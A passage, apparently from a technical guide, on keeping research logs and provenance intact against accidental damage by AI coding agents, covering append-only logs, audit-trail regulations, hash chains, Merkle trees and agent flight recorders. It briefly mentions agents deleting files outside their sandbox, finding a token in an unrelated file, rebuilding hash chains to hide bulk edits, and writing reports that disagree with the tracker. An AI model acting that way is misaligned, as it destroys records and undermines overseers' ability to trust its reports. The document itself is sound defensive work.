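| Monthly | 89 days | 59 to 89 days |

Once that backup is gone, the remaining ones still restore without any error, but they all contain the altered line.

These retention periods are long enough to recover from most deletions. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and Bob found its emptied idea backlog because a count of zero made no sense. But a changed learning rate might go unnoticed until someone writes up the results six months later. By then every backup in the table would contain the wrong rate, and a tool's snapshots would probably have expired.

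Keeping every daily copy of a busy database for years is expensive. Finished logs are much cheaper to keep because they should never change, so the group needs only one copy of each. If the training program sends that copy to separate storage as soon as a run ends, and nobody deletes it, the group can recover the entry however late it discovers the damage. Run 23 would have had a clean copy too, because the program would have saved it on Tuesday morning, before the agent's edit.

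## Correcting a record without overwriting it

A clean copy protects a finished log from later damage, but some entries are wrong from the start, and a correction has to leave them legible. An append-only record keeps the original entries legible because nobody changes or removes them. A correction is a new entry that points to the old one, and a program computes the current state from the whole sequence.

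Software developers call this design event sourcing. *ESAA* (2026) applies it to coding agents and describes the current state as a "projection" of all the events so far. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the state is computed deterministically from the log, so the same entries always give the same state.

### A corrected loss value

Suppose Ines swaps two digits when she logs the loss of run 31 and notices a week later.

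| Entry | Date | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June | Tom | Run 30, loss 2.05 |
| 2 | 4 June | Ines | Run 31, loss 2.01 |
| 3 | 6 June | Tom | Run 32, loss 2.07 |
| 4 | 11 June | Ines | Corrects entry 2: loss 2.10, two digits swapped |

A program reads the entries in order. An ordinary entry adds a run, and a correction replaces the value in the entry it names. After entry 4, the losses are 2.05, 2.10 and 2.07, so run 30 is the best. To reconstruct what the group believed on 10 June, the program stops after entry 3, when run 31 is the best at 2.01. If the group copied run 31's settings for its next experiment on 9 June, a reader can see why from the log.

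Without the pointer, the log would contain two losses for run 31, and a reader couldn't tell whether Ines had corrected a mistake or repeated the run. The pointer also makes a correction reversible. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores a client's budget as $30,000 and later changes it to $50,000. A week after that, the user tells the agent that the $50,000 was an error. Qin and Lu's program follows the link from $50,000 back to $30,000 and restores the earlier value. It also labels each replaced value as either outdated, if it was once true, or wrong, if it never was, like the loss of 2.01.

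When two entries disagree and neither refers to the other, trusting the later one is simple but risky. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a program that applies fixed rules and can leave a conflict open. Compared with a program that always took the last entry, it made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, but it also decided fewer cases.

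An append-only log doesn't stop an agent from making a bad bulk edit. If an agent were told to change 3e-4 to 1e-4 everywhere, it could append 36 false corrections, and the current view would show the wrong rate for those runs. But the log would still contain the original entries, and cancelling the corrections would restore the view exactly, which reversing a find-and-replace can't do.

New entries can still go missing when several programs write to an append-only log at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured a loss of 9.66% of entries with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A lock that made the programs take turns reduced the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The agent system in *L3M* (2026) has only one component that writes to the log, and everything else sends entries to that component's queue.

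### Who can still delete an entry

People use "append-only" for three arrangements that differ a great deal in strength.

| Arrangement | What prevents a change | Who can still delete |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | A rule that people and agents are supposed to follow | Anyone who can write to the file |
| Software permission | The operating system or database accepts only new entries | An administrator, or an agent with an administrator's privileges |
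| Write-once storage | The storage system refuses changes until a set date | Nobody through the system before that date, then anyone with permission to delete |

The agent Bob keeps its journals under a strict append-only rule, and they survived the session that wiped its idea backlog. Bob argues that the same rule would have saved the backlog. That is doubtful if the rule is only an instruction, because an agent that misreads "update" as "replace" can make the same mistake with a journal.

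A sensible default makes a convention easier to keep. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, lets users rescore a finished test with a new method. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect by default saves the result in a new file whose name ends in "-scored" and leaves the original unchanged, though users can choose to overwrite the original.

Software permissions are firmer. On Linux, an administrator can mark a file as append-only, and `sed -i` then fails because it can't replace the file. A database can let an agent's account add rows but not change or delete them. Neither limit holds if the agent runs with the administrator's privileges.

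Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), used to mean optical disks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accepted a combination of hardware and software in 2003 and software alone in 2019, as it explains in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. The lock does not stop anyone from destroying the disks, and the group should check whether its provider lets an administrator lift the lock. If the training program sends a wrong entry, nobody can remove it before the lock expires, so people have to correct it with a new one.

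### Rules older than AI agents

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a rule for the electronic records that companies must keep under its other regulations, such as those on making drugs. The rule, 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), requires a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Under the rule, "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information", so a company may correct a measurement, but an inspector must still be able to read the first value. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

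Some food-safety records are exempt from Part 11 but have a similar rule. Under the eCFR's *General requirements applying to records*, they must be "accurate, indelible, and legible", and staff must make them at the time of the activity they document.

Practice has lagged behind the regulation. In 2003 the FDA said it would not enforce Part 11's audit-trail requirement for the time being, though the underlying manufacturing rules still applied, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026). Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls the audit-trail clause one of the most under-implemented in the field. Many teams log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough. But a note that Ines changed run 31 on 11 June would not meet the standard unless it also preserved the earlier value, 2.01.

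For years, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 required brokers to keep electronic records in write-once storage. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead keep a complete audit trail. Under the current text in the eCFR, the trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time, the identity of any individual who made it, and enough information to recreate the original record.

The SEC added the second option because write-once storage had become an expensive duplicate. Brokers worked in one system and copied their records to another only to satisfy the rule. The copies were hard to search, so SEC staff normally asked for records from the working system and used the write-once copy only if they suspected someone had altered a record. Industry groups wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a testable requirement that the system be able to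 produce the original of a changed record.

For a group that uses agents, the main weakness of an audit trail is that it records only the changes made through its own software. If an agent runs `sed -i` on the underlying files, the old value is lost and the trail has no record of the change. Write-once storage blocks that command too, but it is poorly suited to documents that people revise every day. The SEC lets brokers use both, for instance write-once storage for emails and an audit trail for other records. The research group could keep the logs of finished runs in write-once storage and use an audit trail for its experiment plans.

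The SEC's rule requires the audit trail to cover automated actions, but it requires a name only when an individual made the change. A research group that uses agents should also log which agent acted and for whom. The rule applies only to final records, so a broker can change its list of trades all day without a trail and needs one only for the finished daily record. A research group needs a similar cut-off, such as the end of a run.

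### Entries that cannot stay as they are

If a training script prints a database password in the log of run 31, the group should first change the password, since someone may already have copied it. That may make the old line harmless. If the password still has to be removed from the log, an administrator can replace it with a marker, such as "password removed by Tom, 12 June", and leave the rest of the line. Readers can then see that something is missing, but they have to trust Tom that it was only a password. The line also stops matching any earlier hash of it, which is a problem for logs that use hash chains to reveal changes.

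The group could remove the whole line and keep its hash, so that anyone with a copy could show it is genuine. *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) considers purging logs in this way and concludes that it can't guarantee accountability, because the person who manages the log could also delete entries for bad reasons. The hash can also leak the password, because someone who knows the rest of the line can try likely passwords until the hash matches. Adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret.

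Write-once storage rules out both methods until the lock expires. The program that sends logs there should therefore search them for passwords first.

Personal data also raise a legal problem, because EU law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the law. A blockchain is an append-only database that many parties hold copies of, so deleting data from it is harder than deleting a line from one group's log, but the techniques are much the same.

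One option is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and store the keys outside the log. To erase someone's data, the group destroys that person's key. The entry stays in place and its hash still matches, but nobody can read it. The EDPB warns that this lasts only until someone breaks the encryption, and that it fails if the key has leaked. The EDPB also still treats encrypted personal data as personal data. A log with fully encrypted entries is almost impossible to search, according to *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021). If an agent accidentally wipes the key folder, every encrypted entry becomes unreadable. Backing up the keys reduces that risk, but the group then has to destroy every copy of a person's key to erase their data.

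The EDPB prefers to keep personal data out of the permanent record altogether. For example, the log could contain the line "customer 4417 reported a fault", while an ordinary table holds the customer's name. Deleting the name from the table leaves the log intact. But the table isn't append-only, and the number still connects all that customer's entries, which together may identify the person.

People can also demand that false data about them be corrected. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling the first is sometimes enough, but says other cases require erasure. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticizes the board for not exploring what this means in practice. A group that relies on new entries to correct old ones therefore can't be sure it always complies with the law.

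### Old entries in an old format

An unchanged entry can still become useless if new software can't read it. Suppose the group's older logs record the learning rate as "lr", but its new software requires "learning_rate" and a second setting, "warmup", which nobody logged before. Having an agent convert all the old entries would be a bulk edit of historical records, with the usual risks.

The alternative is to convert old entries whenever someone opens the log. Each entry has a format number, and a small program displays old formats in the current one without changing what is stored. It shows "lr" as "learning_rate" and gives "warmup" as "not recorded", because filling in a default of 0 would be a false statement about the old runs.

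This approach requires somebody to maintain the translator for as long as the group keeps the logs. The translator is also live content that an agent may edit, and one mistake in it can make thousands of old entries appear wrong even though every stored entry is intact. The group should therefore test the translator on a few old entries whose correct reading they know.

In the US, Part 11 requires companies to be able to retrieve records and produce readable copies throughout the retention period, so preserving the data alone is not enough. Rule 17a-4 lets brokers use a changed computer system to reproduce certain reports on unusual account activity, provided they add a record explaining each change that affected the reports. A short note explaining each change of format would serve the same purpose for the research group.

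### Storage and clutter

Keeping every text entry takes little storage. If each of the group's 50,000 agent tasks a year produces a one-megabyte run log, the logs total 50 gigabytes a year, which fits easily on a laptop. Saved models and raw data are much larger, so the group can delete them on a schedule and record what it deleted and when in a new entry.

Long logs take longer to read. In Jing's system, finding a recent record among 50,000 lines took about 164 milliseconds when the program scanned the whole log. Reading backwards from the end cut this to less than a millisecond, though finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds.

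Old entries can also mislead an agent. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two fairly small models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements, but when an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The test probably exaggerates the effect for private logs, because many of the outdated facts were true in the real world and the updates were invented, so the models' general knowledge favored the wrong answer. But Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found that models often accept an outdated assumption when a user's question contains one.

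The remedy is to show agents the current values and keep the full log behind them. When Qin and Lu's program dropped replaced statements before the model read them, outdated answers fell from 19.4% to 10.9%. In another test, where facts changed repeatedly, the program remained 100% accurate, while a model that had to work out the latest value from the stored history fell to 25%. In a third test, the program recovered from every mistaken update, while a memory that overwrites old values recovered from none. This result follows almost directly from the design, because overwriting removes the value that would need to be restored.

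Some agent software already keeps the log separate from the model's input. In *L3M*, a summary can replace old messages in the input while the messages stay in the log. When the framework in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) shortens the history, it logs an event that lists which earlier events it removed from the model's input. If the software removes a user's instruction from the input, a person can still find it in such a log.

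Old entries should not be hidden completely. *PACMI* (2026) points out that outdated memories can still be useful. For example, an agent needs the old loss of 2.01 to explain why the group copied run 31's settings. The current view can show "run 31, loss 2.10, corrects entry 2" and let the agent look up the original.

This works only if the agent reads the view. An agent that searches the project folder from a shell will find 2.01 in the raw log and may miss the correction further down, so the group should store the log outside that folder and put only the view inside it. A bulk edit can still damage the view, but a program can rebuild it from the log.

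## Logs that reveal a changed entry

Append-only restrictions can fail without leaving a trace. If an agent with administrator privileges runs a find-and-replace over a plain text log, nobody can tell from the resulting file that some lines were changed. A tamper-evident log does not prevent the edit, but it lets people find out afterwards that an old entry has changed.

Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Cryptography can only ensure that a later check detects the deletion. Preventing deletion requires a write-once disk or a paper printout.

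### A hash chain over three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The logging program stores a hash next to each entry, which it computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros.

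Suppose the research group's log has three entries, and an agent changes 3e-4 to 1e-4 everywhere. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Text before the edit | Stored hash | Text after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run 20, cancelled | 7c1e | run 20, cancelled | 7c1e |
| 2 | run 21, learning rate 3e-4, loss 2.10 | a94b | run 21, learning rate 1e-4, loss 2.10 | 03d8 |
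| 3 | run 22, learning rate 1e-4, loss 2.31 | 5f20 | run 22, learning rate 1e-4, loss 2.31 | e6b7 |

To check the log, a program recomputes the hashes in order, starting with the first entry, and compares them with the stored ones. Entry 1 matches, but entry 2 does not because its text has changed. Entry 3 also fails, although its text is the same, because its hash depends on the hash of entry 2.

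In a longer log, every hash after the first altered line would fail, so the result would not show how many lines had changed. The program can list only the altered lines by computing each hash from the previous entry's stored hash instead of the recomputed one. Entry 3 then passes because a94b and its unchanged text still give 5f20.

### When a script rebuilds the chain

The hashes in this example are in the same file as the entries, so an agent can replace both. Its script might read the log, change the rate, and save the result with the group's own logging code, which computes new hashes, so every check passes. An agent could also mistake a failed check for a bug and fix it by running the command that recomputes the hashes.

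Git has a similar gap. Its hashes link commits, not individual log lines, so a commit that rewrites 36 log entries is valid. The old text stays in the history, but Git's checks still pass.

Detection therefore depends on something the agent can't redo, such as a digital signature, a value that a program computes from data with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An agent that rebuilds the log can't sign the new version without the private key. Storing the key on the same machine is risky because the agent may find it, as PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file. A separate signing service is safer, but it has to compare each new version of the log with the last one it signed, or it will sign the rebuilt log too.

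The other option is an external checkpoint, a hash of the log's state that someone keeps where neither the agent nor the logging program can change it. For example, Tom could note in his own account that the hash after three entries was 5f20. After the rebuild it is e6b7, so he would know that those entries had changed. One short value covers the whole log because each hash depends on all the earlier text.

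A checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when someone made it. If Tom makes one every night, a script that alters a Tuesday-morning entry on Tuesday afternoon and rebuilds the chain will go undetected.

### A new key for every entry

A scheme from the late 1990s narrows this gap. Schneier and Kelsey describe it in the conference paper above and in a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It involves a logging machine that an attacker might take over and a trusted machine that it contacts only occasionally. The two share a secret key at the start. The logging machine then does the following for each entry:

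1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new hash. Only someone with that key can produce or check the code.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so someone who takes over the machine after entry 100 gets the key for entry 101 but can't work out the first 100 keys. A script that rebuilt the log would need those keys, which no longer exist on that machine. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every entry.

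The scheme can't protect entries that the machine writes after the takeover, because the attacker then decides what goes into the log. Schneier and Kelsey also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need the scheme, since it can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most groups that use AI agents have such a connection, and for them a copy in separate storage is simpler and also preserves the text.

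### Checking one entry among millions

A hash chain is slow to check when the log is large. To prove that an entry belongs to a log with a known final hash, the log's owner has to supply a hash for every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculate that for a log of 80 million events this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Their alternative, based on a Merkle tree, needs about 3 KB.

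A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. In a tree of eight entries, h(1–4) is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h(1–8) |
| Fours | h(1–4), h(5–8) |
| Pairs | h(1–2), h(3–4), h(5–6), h(7–8) |
| Single entries | h(1), h(2), h(3), h(4), h(5), h(6), h(7), h(8) |

If an agent changes entry 2, then h(2), h(1–2), h(1–4) and the root all change. The other hashes stay the same.

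An inclusion proof lets someone check that an entry is in the log without reading the other entries. Suppose Tom has the root of an eight-entry log and wants to check entry 2. The log's owner sends him the entry and the hashes h(1), h(3–4) and h(5–8). Tom hashes the entry to get h(2), combines it with h(1) to get h(1–2), combines that with h(3–4) to get h(1–4), and combines that with h(5–8). If the result equals his root, the entry is in the log exactly as he received it.

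A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose Tom saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The owner sends h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). Tom first combines h(1–4) with h(5–6), which should give his old root. He then combines h(5–6) with h(7–8) to get h(5–8), and combines h(1–4) with h(5–8), which should give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If an agent altered entry 2 in the meantime, no value of h(1–4) produces both roots.

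The number of hashes in an inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the entries adds only about one hash. A proof for eight entries needs 3 hashes, and one for a simple tree of 80 million would need about 27. The proofs that Crosby and Wallach measured are somewhat larger than 27 hashes, but still far smaller than 800 MB.

A computer can recheck the whole hash chain for a log of a few thousand lines almost instantly, so the group gains little from a tree. Trees are more useful for very large logs, or when an outsider should be able to verify one entry without seeing the rest.

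### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the site's real owner can search the logs for certificates that nobody there requested, although the logs do not prevent authorities from issuing them. The logs use essentially the tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed, with a different rule for trees that are not full.

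A dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other mechanisms and say that, without those mechanisms, users have to trust each log. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains why the deception is hard to keep up. A reader who remembers the last root will accept only later versions that extend it, so the operator has to maintain the false version for that reader indefinitely, and the deception fails if the reader ever compares roots with someone else.

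The logs have also become simpler to run. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, planned to shut down its logs of the original design by the end of February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the newer kind, which readers download as ordinary files called tiles (Let's Encrypt, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* estimates that a typical proof in a log of 100 million entries would require about 24 KB of tiles.

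A research group could copy this design, but it would have to schedule the checks itself. Certificate Transparency works because browsers and site owners have their own reasons to keep checking, and the group's run logs would not have those readers. Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, and that a dishonest operator can freely alter anything it knows will go unchecked. One automatic comparison a day is probably enough to catch accidents, because an agent does not time its mistakes to avoid the check.

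### Three designs for agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these ideas to agents' run logs. They differ most in where they store the evidence an agent would have to alter to hide a change.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a program that keeps that evidence on a public blockchain. The program intercepts each tool call and records what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning. A hash chain links the events. After every 100 events, the program builds a Merkle tree, combines its root with the previous result, and publishes the new 32-byte value as an external checkpoint.

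The researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With checkpoints on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
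| Made a second version with valid hashes of its own | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event because this system stores each event's hash in the next one. The case in the bottom row is closest to a script that edits a log and rebuilds the chain, because both leave a log with no internal mismatch. Only the external checkpoint detected the change in that case. These percentages follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

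The overhead is small. Recording an event takes a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in 100 takes roughly 30 milliseconds because the program also prepares a checkpoint. The researchers project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent performs one action per second, up to 100 seconds of events have no checkpoint yet. Making a checkpoint every 10 events cuts this to 10 seconds and raises the projected cost on the low-cost blockchain to $22.95.

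Most groups don't need a blockchain to detect changed log entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal checks. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organizations that have not agreed on who will hold the checkpoints.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle tree of agents' actions on the user's own computer. An agent runs a command itself and then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the agent's permissions and the format of the report, then adds an entry. This takes a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof is 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. Because PunkGo currently loads every hash each time it adds an entry, Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

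To test detection, Zhang submitted five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The changed entry's hash no longer matched, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root. Zhang did not rebuild the tree in this test, but acknowledges that someone with administrator access could stop PunkGo, edit the database and construct a new tree. PunkGo can export signed roots for an outside party to keep, but it does not yet publish them anywhere. Until it does, its protection against a rebuilt log depends on the agent not having administrator access.

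Jing's separation-of-duties design, mentioned earlier because it lost entries, relies mostly on prevention. One component drafts an action, another approves or refuses it, a third carries it out, and a fourth reviews the ledger. The ledger is stored outside the area where the agent can write, and it records each decision, execution, receipt and closing step. When one program wrote at a time, it recorded all four of these steps for every action. Jing describes no hash chain for the ledger.

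The sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only on the workspace's own drive. In one of 66 test cases, the agent deleted a file on another drive, with no error message. A ledger on a second drive could apparently disappear in the same way, though an external checkpoint would at least reveal the loss. The program that reads the ledger also silently skips damaged lines, so Jing had to add a separate check to count them. A hash chain would make verification fail at a damaged line.

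Jing uses hashes to protect approvals. The component that approves a script stores a hash of the exact version it approved, and the component that runs the script checks the hash first. In one group of attacks, which included changing a script after approval, this raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The same check would stop a bulk edit from altering a script between its approval and execution.

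### After a hash fails to match

The group still needs backups because a hash can't restore the old text. If the Agent Flight Recorder's full event data are lost and no copy exists, the blockchain proves only that a log existed.

A stored hash can sometimes confirm a guess, though. When the group restored its log from Monday's backup, it could not tell whether run 23 had used 3e-4 or 1e-4. With a hash chain, it could have put each rate into the line, computed the hash, and checked which result matched the stored hash. This works only if the agent's script didn't change the stored hashes, the rest of the line is intact, and there are few possible values.

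A matching hash does not show that an entry was true or that the log is complete. PunkGo, for example, will record a false report if an agent submits one.

### Planned changes to old entries

Legitimate changes also set off the alarm. Removing a password or converting a log to a new format changes its hashes, just as an edited comment changed the migration file's checksum and stopped Swanson's server. If this happens often, people will probably start accepting new hashes without looking at what changed. Converting old entries only for display, as described earlier, avoids most such cases. When the stored text really has to change, the group needs a fixed procedure:

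1. Someone checks the log against the latest checkpoint, so that the planned change can't hide earlier damage.
2. They save the old file and its hashes in separate storage. If the aim is to remove a password or personal data, they save only the hashes, once they have checked that nobody could use them to guess the removed text.
3. A script makes the change, and a second script confirms that everything else is the same.
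4. A person adds an entry that gives the reason, the approver's name, a hash of the script, and the log's final hash before the change.
5. The person who keeps the checkpoints adds a new one and retains the old ones.

The agent should not be able to complete the last two steps itself. Otherwise it could make an accidental bulk edit look like an approved migration.

A log can enforce a rule about which entries may be deleted. In a design by Crosby and Wallach, the program that adds an entry can mark it as important. Each hash higher up the tree also covers a mark, which is set if any entry below it is marked important. If only entries 2 and 5 of the eight are marked, the group can delete entries 3 and 4 and keep h(3–4) with its unset mark. An auditor can then confirm from the root that the missing branch contained no entries marked important, without seeing the deleted text. The group has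 to choose the rule when it creates the log, and a result that someone forgot to mark can be deleted with a valid proof.

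## Recording where each item came from

Provenance is the information that lets a reader trace a number back to the dataset, settings and code that produced it. A tamper-evident log doesn't provide this information. Suppose the research group publishes a table that gives a loss of 2.10 for alder. To judge that figure, a reader has to trace it to run 21, and then to what that run used. A bulk edit can destroy provenance without changing any measurements.

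### Entities, activities and agents

The usual model of provenance is *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The word "agent" is broader here than in AI, since Ines, her employer and a coding agent would all count.

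The chain behind the published table would look like this:

| Item | What its provenance states |
|---|---|
| Settings file | Ines wrote it, with a learning rate of 3e-4 |
| Run 21 | It used the settings file, the dataset and one version of the training code, and Ines started it |
| Result file | Run 21 produced it, with a loss of 2.10 |
| Published table | Tom's script produced it from the result files of runs 21 and 22 |

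An edit can create a new entity by changing the "fixed aspects" of the old one. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities. By the same logic, the versions of a log before and after a find-and-replace are two entities, and the agent that made the edit bears some responsibility for the second. But both have the same file name, so provenance written for the old version now appears to describe the new one.

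W3C also warns that a process can use something without its result being derived from it. A painter may mix a color and never put it on the canvas. A training program may read a settings file but take the learning rate from the command line. The provenance of a run should therefore include the final values the program used, as well as the files it read.

### Broken links between intact values

Links between items usually depend on a name, a path, a date or an author. A bulk edit that changes one of these can break the link even if every measurement stays correct.

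| What the edit changes | What depended on it | What a reader finds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The folder "runs/alder" becomes "runs/birch" | The published table cites "runs/alder/21" | Nothing |
| The dataset "reviews-v2" becomes "reviews" | Older settings files use "reviews" for a different dataset | The wrong dataset |
| `sed -i` gives every file it processes a new modification date | A script matches results to code versions by date | The wrong code |
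| A team name replaces personal names | A note says whom to ask about run 21 | Nobody in particular |

The missing folder is the least harmful of these because the reader knows that something is wrong. The renamed dataset is worse because the old settings files now seem to refer to data the runs never used.

Checking items separately does not reveal broken links between them. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a system for recording research by AI agents. Luo packaged the records of 20 real machine-learning runs and made six damaged copies of each package. In 20 of the 120 copies, a link pointed to an item that did not exist. All 20 passed a check of each item's hash and a rerun of the experiment, because the code and the result were intact. Only a check of the package's structure, including its links, rejected them.

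Simpler tools did just as well overall. Git and a hash of the whole folder detected all 120 damaged copies when Luo compared them with an intact copy kept elsewhere. These tools reported only which files had changed, whereas Luo's program identified the broken link. Luo designed the faults, so the test doesn't measure how often such damage occurs.

### Identifiers that survive a rename

One remedy is to identify a file by its hash. If a published table cites a result file by the shortened hash "e907", renaming the folder does not affect the citation, and an edited copy of the file will not match it.

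However, harmless changes also produce a new identifier. For structured files, a program can avoid this by converting the file to a standard layout before hashing it. In Luo's test, this kind of hash stayed the same when spacing and field order changed, while ordinary hashes did not. This helps with the earlier problem of telling a tidied log from a falsified one, but only for formats that a program can parse.

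Hashes work poorly as identifiers for things that people expect to change. For example, rebasing a Git branch gives the same change a new commit hash. So agentdiff, a tool that records which code an agent wrote, gives each record a random identifier and treats the commit hash as extra information.

The group could handle model names in the same way, with a permanent identifier for each model and a separate table of names.

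| Identifier | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| model-07 | alder | 12 January |
| model-07 | birch | 20 May |

The renaming then adds one row to the table. The log line from 2 March contains "model-07", which is still correct, so nobody has a reason to edit it. A program can show readers the name that applied on the date of the entry. The table's old rows are historical records, so the table should accept only new rows.

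A bulk edit can also damage the identifiers. A common format for random identifiers, UUID version 4, has five groups of hexadecimal digits separated by hyphens, and the third group always starts with 4. If the second group ends in "3e", the identifier contains "3e-4". The same string can appear less often at two other positions, so about one identifier in 230 contains it. The group's find-and-replace would turn each of these into a different but valid identifier. Matching only whole values avoids the problem, as does using plain hashes, which contain no hyphens.

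### Proving the learning rate of run 21

After the find-and-replace, the log can no longer show that run 21 used 3e-4, but settings saved with each run can.

Experiment trackers, such as MLflow, do this automatically. They record a run's settings and results, the commit of the code, and the software environment. Suppose the group's tracker also stored the hash of each settings file, and that the hash for run 21 is "c41d". The group can then establish the original rate in four steps:

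1. Someone fetches the saved settings file for run 21 from separate storage.
2. They compute its hash and get c41d, which matches the tracker.
3. They open the file and find a rate of 3e-4, so the log line is wrong.
4. They confirm from an external checkpoint or a dated copy that the tracker already contained c41d before the agent's edit.

Without the last step, someone could have replaced both the file and its hash.

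The method can work even if the saved settings were in the project folder and the agent changed them too. As with the log line for run 23, the group can try each rate and see which one gives the stored hash. For run 21, that rate is 3e-4. The file for run 22 contained 1e-4 from the start, so its hash would still match. The group could then tell the two cases apart, even though the edit had made them look the same.

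If no settings or hashes survive, the group can rerun the experiment at both rates and see which gives a loss of 2.10. This is weaker evidence because training involves random choices, and a rerun repeats them only if the group saved the seed, the number that determines them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the work it covered disclosed code but only 38% disclosed seeds and execution traces.

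The survey also notes that an agent may write a report that disagrees with the tracker, and that nobody will know until someone compares the two.

### Who changed a line

Git's blame command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file, with its author and date. After a mass change, it shows the same commit for every affected line and no longer shows the earlier authors, though they remain in the history. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes one such change, in which researchers used coding agents to move MHCflurry, an immunology research program, to a different machine-learning library. The move changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

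Rhoden's *blame* (2019), a change to Git's code, lets users list commits that `git blame` should skip. For each line that a skipped commit changed, Git finds the line at the corresponding position in the previous version and credits whoever last changed that one. This match is a guess, so if the skipped commit swapped two lines, Git credits each to the other's author. If the commit split one line into several, some of the new lines may have no counterpart and stay attributed to the skipped commit. Rhoden recommends two settings that mark the lines attributed by guesswork and those Git could not reassign.

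In historical records, Git's guess about who wrote the earlier version of a line can mislead readers more when it is correct than when it is wrong. If the group skips the learning-rate commit, Git correctly finds that Ines wrote the earlier version of run 21's line, but it shows her name and the original date next to "learning rate 1e-4", which she never wrote. Anyone who checks the line's history will think she entered the wrong rate.

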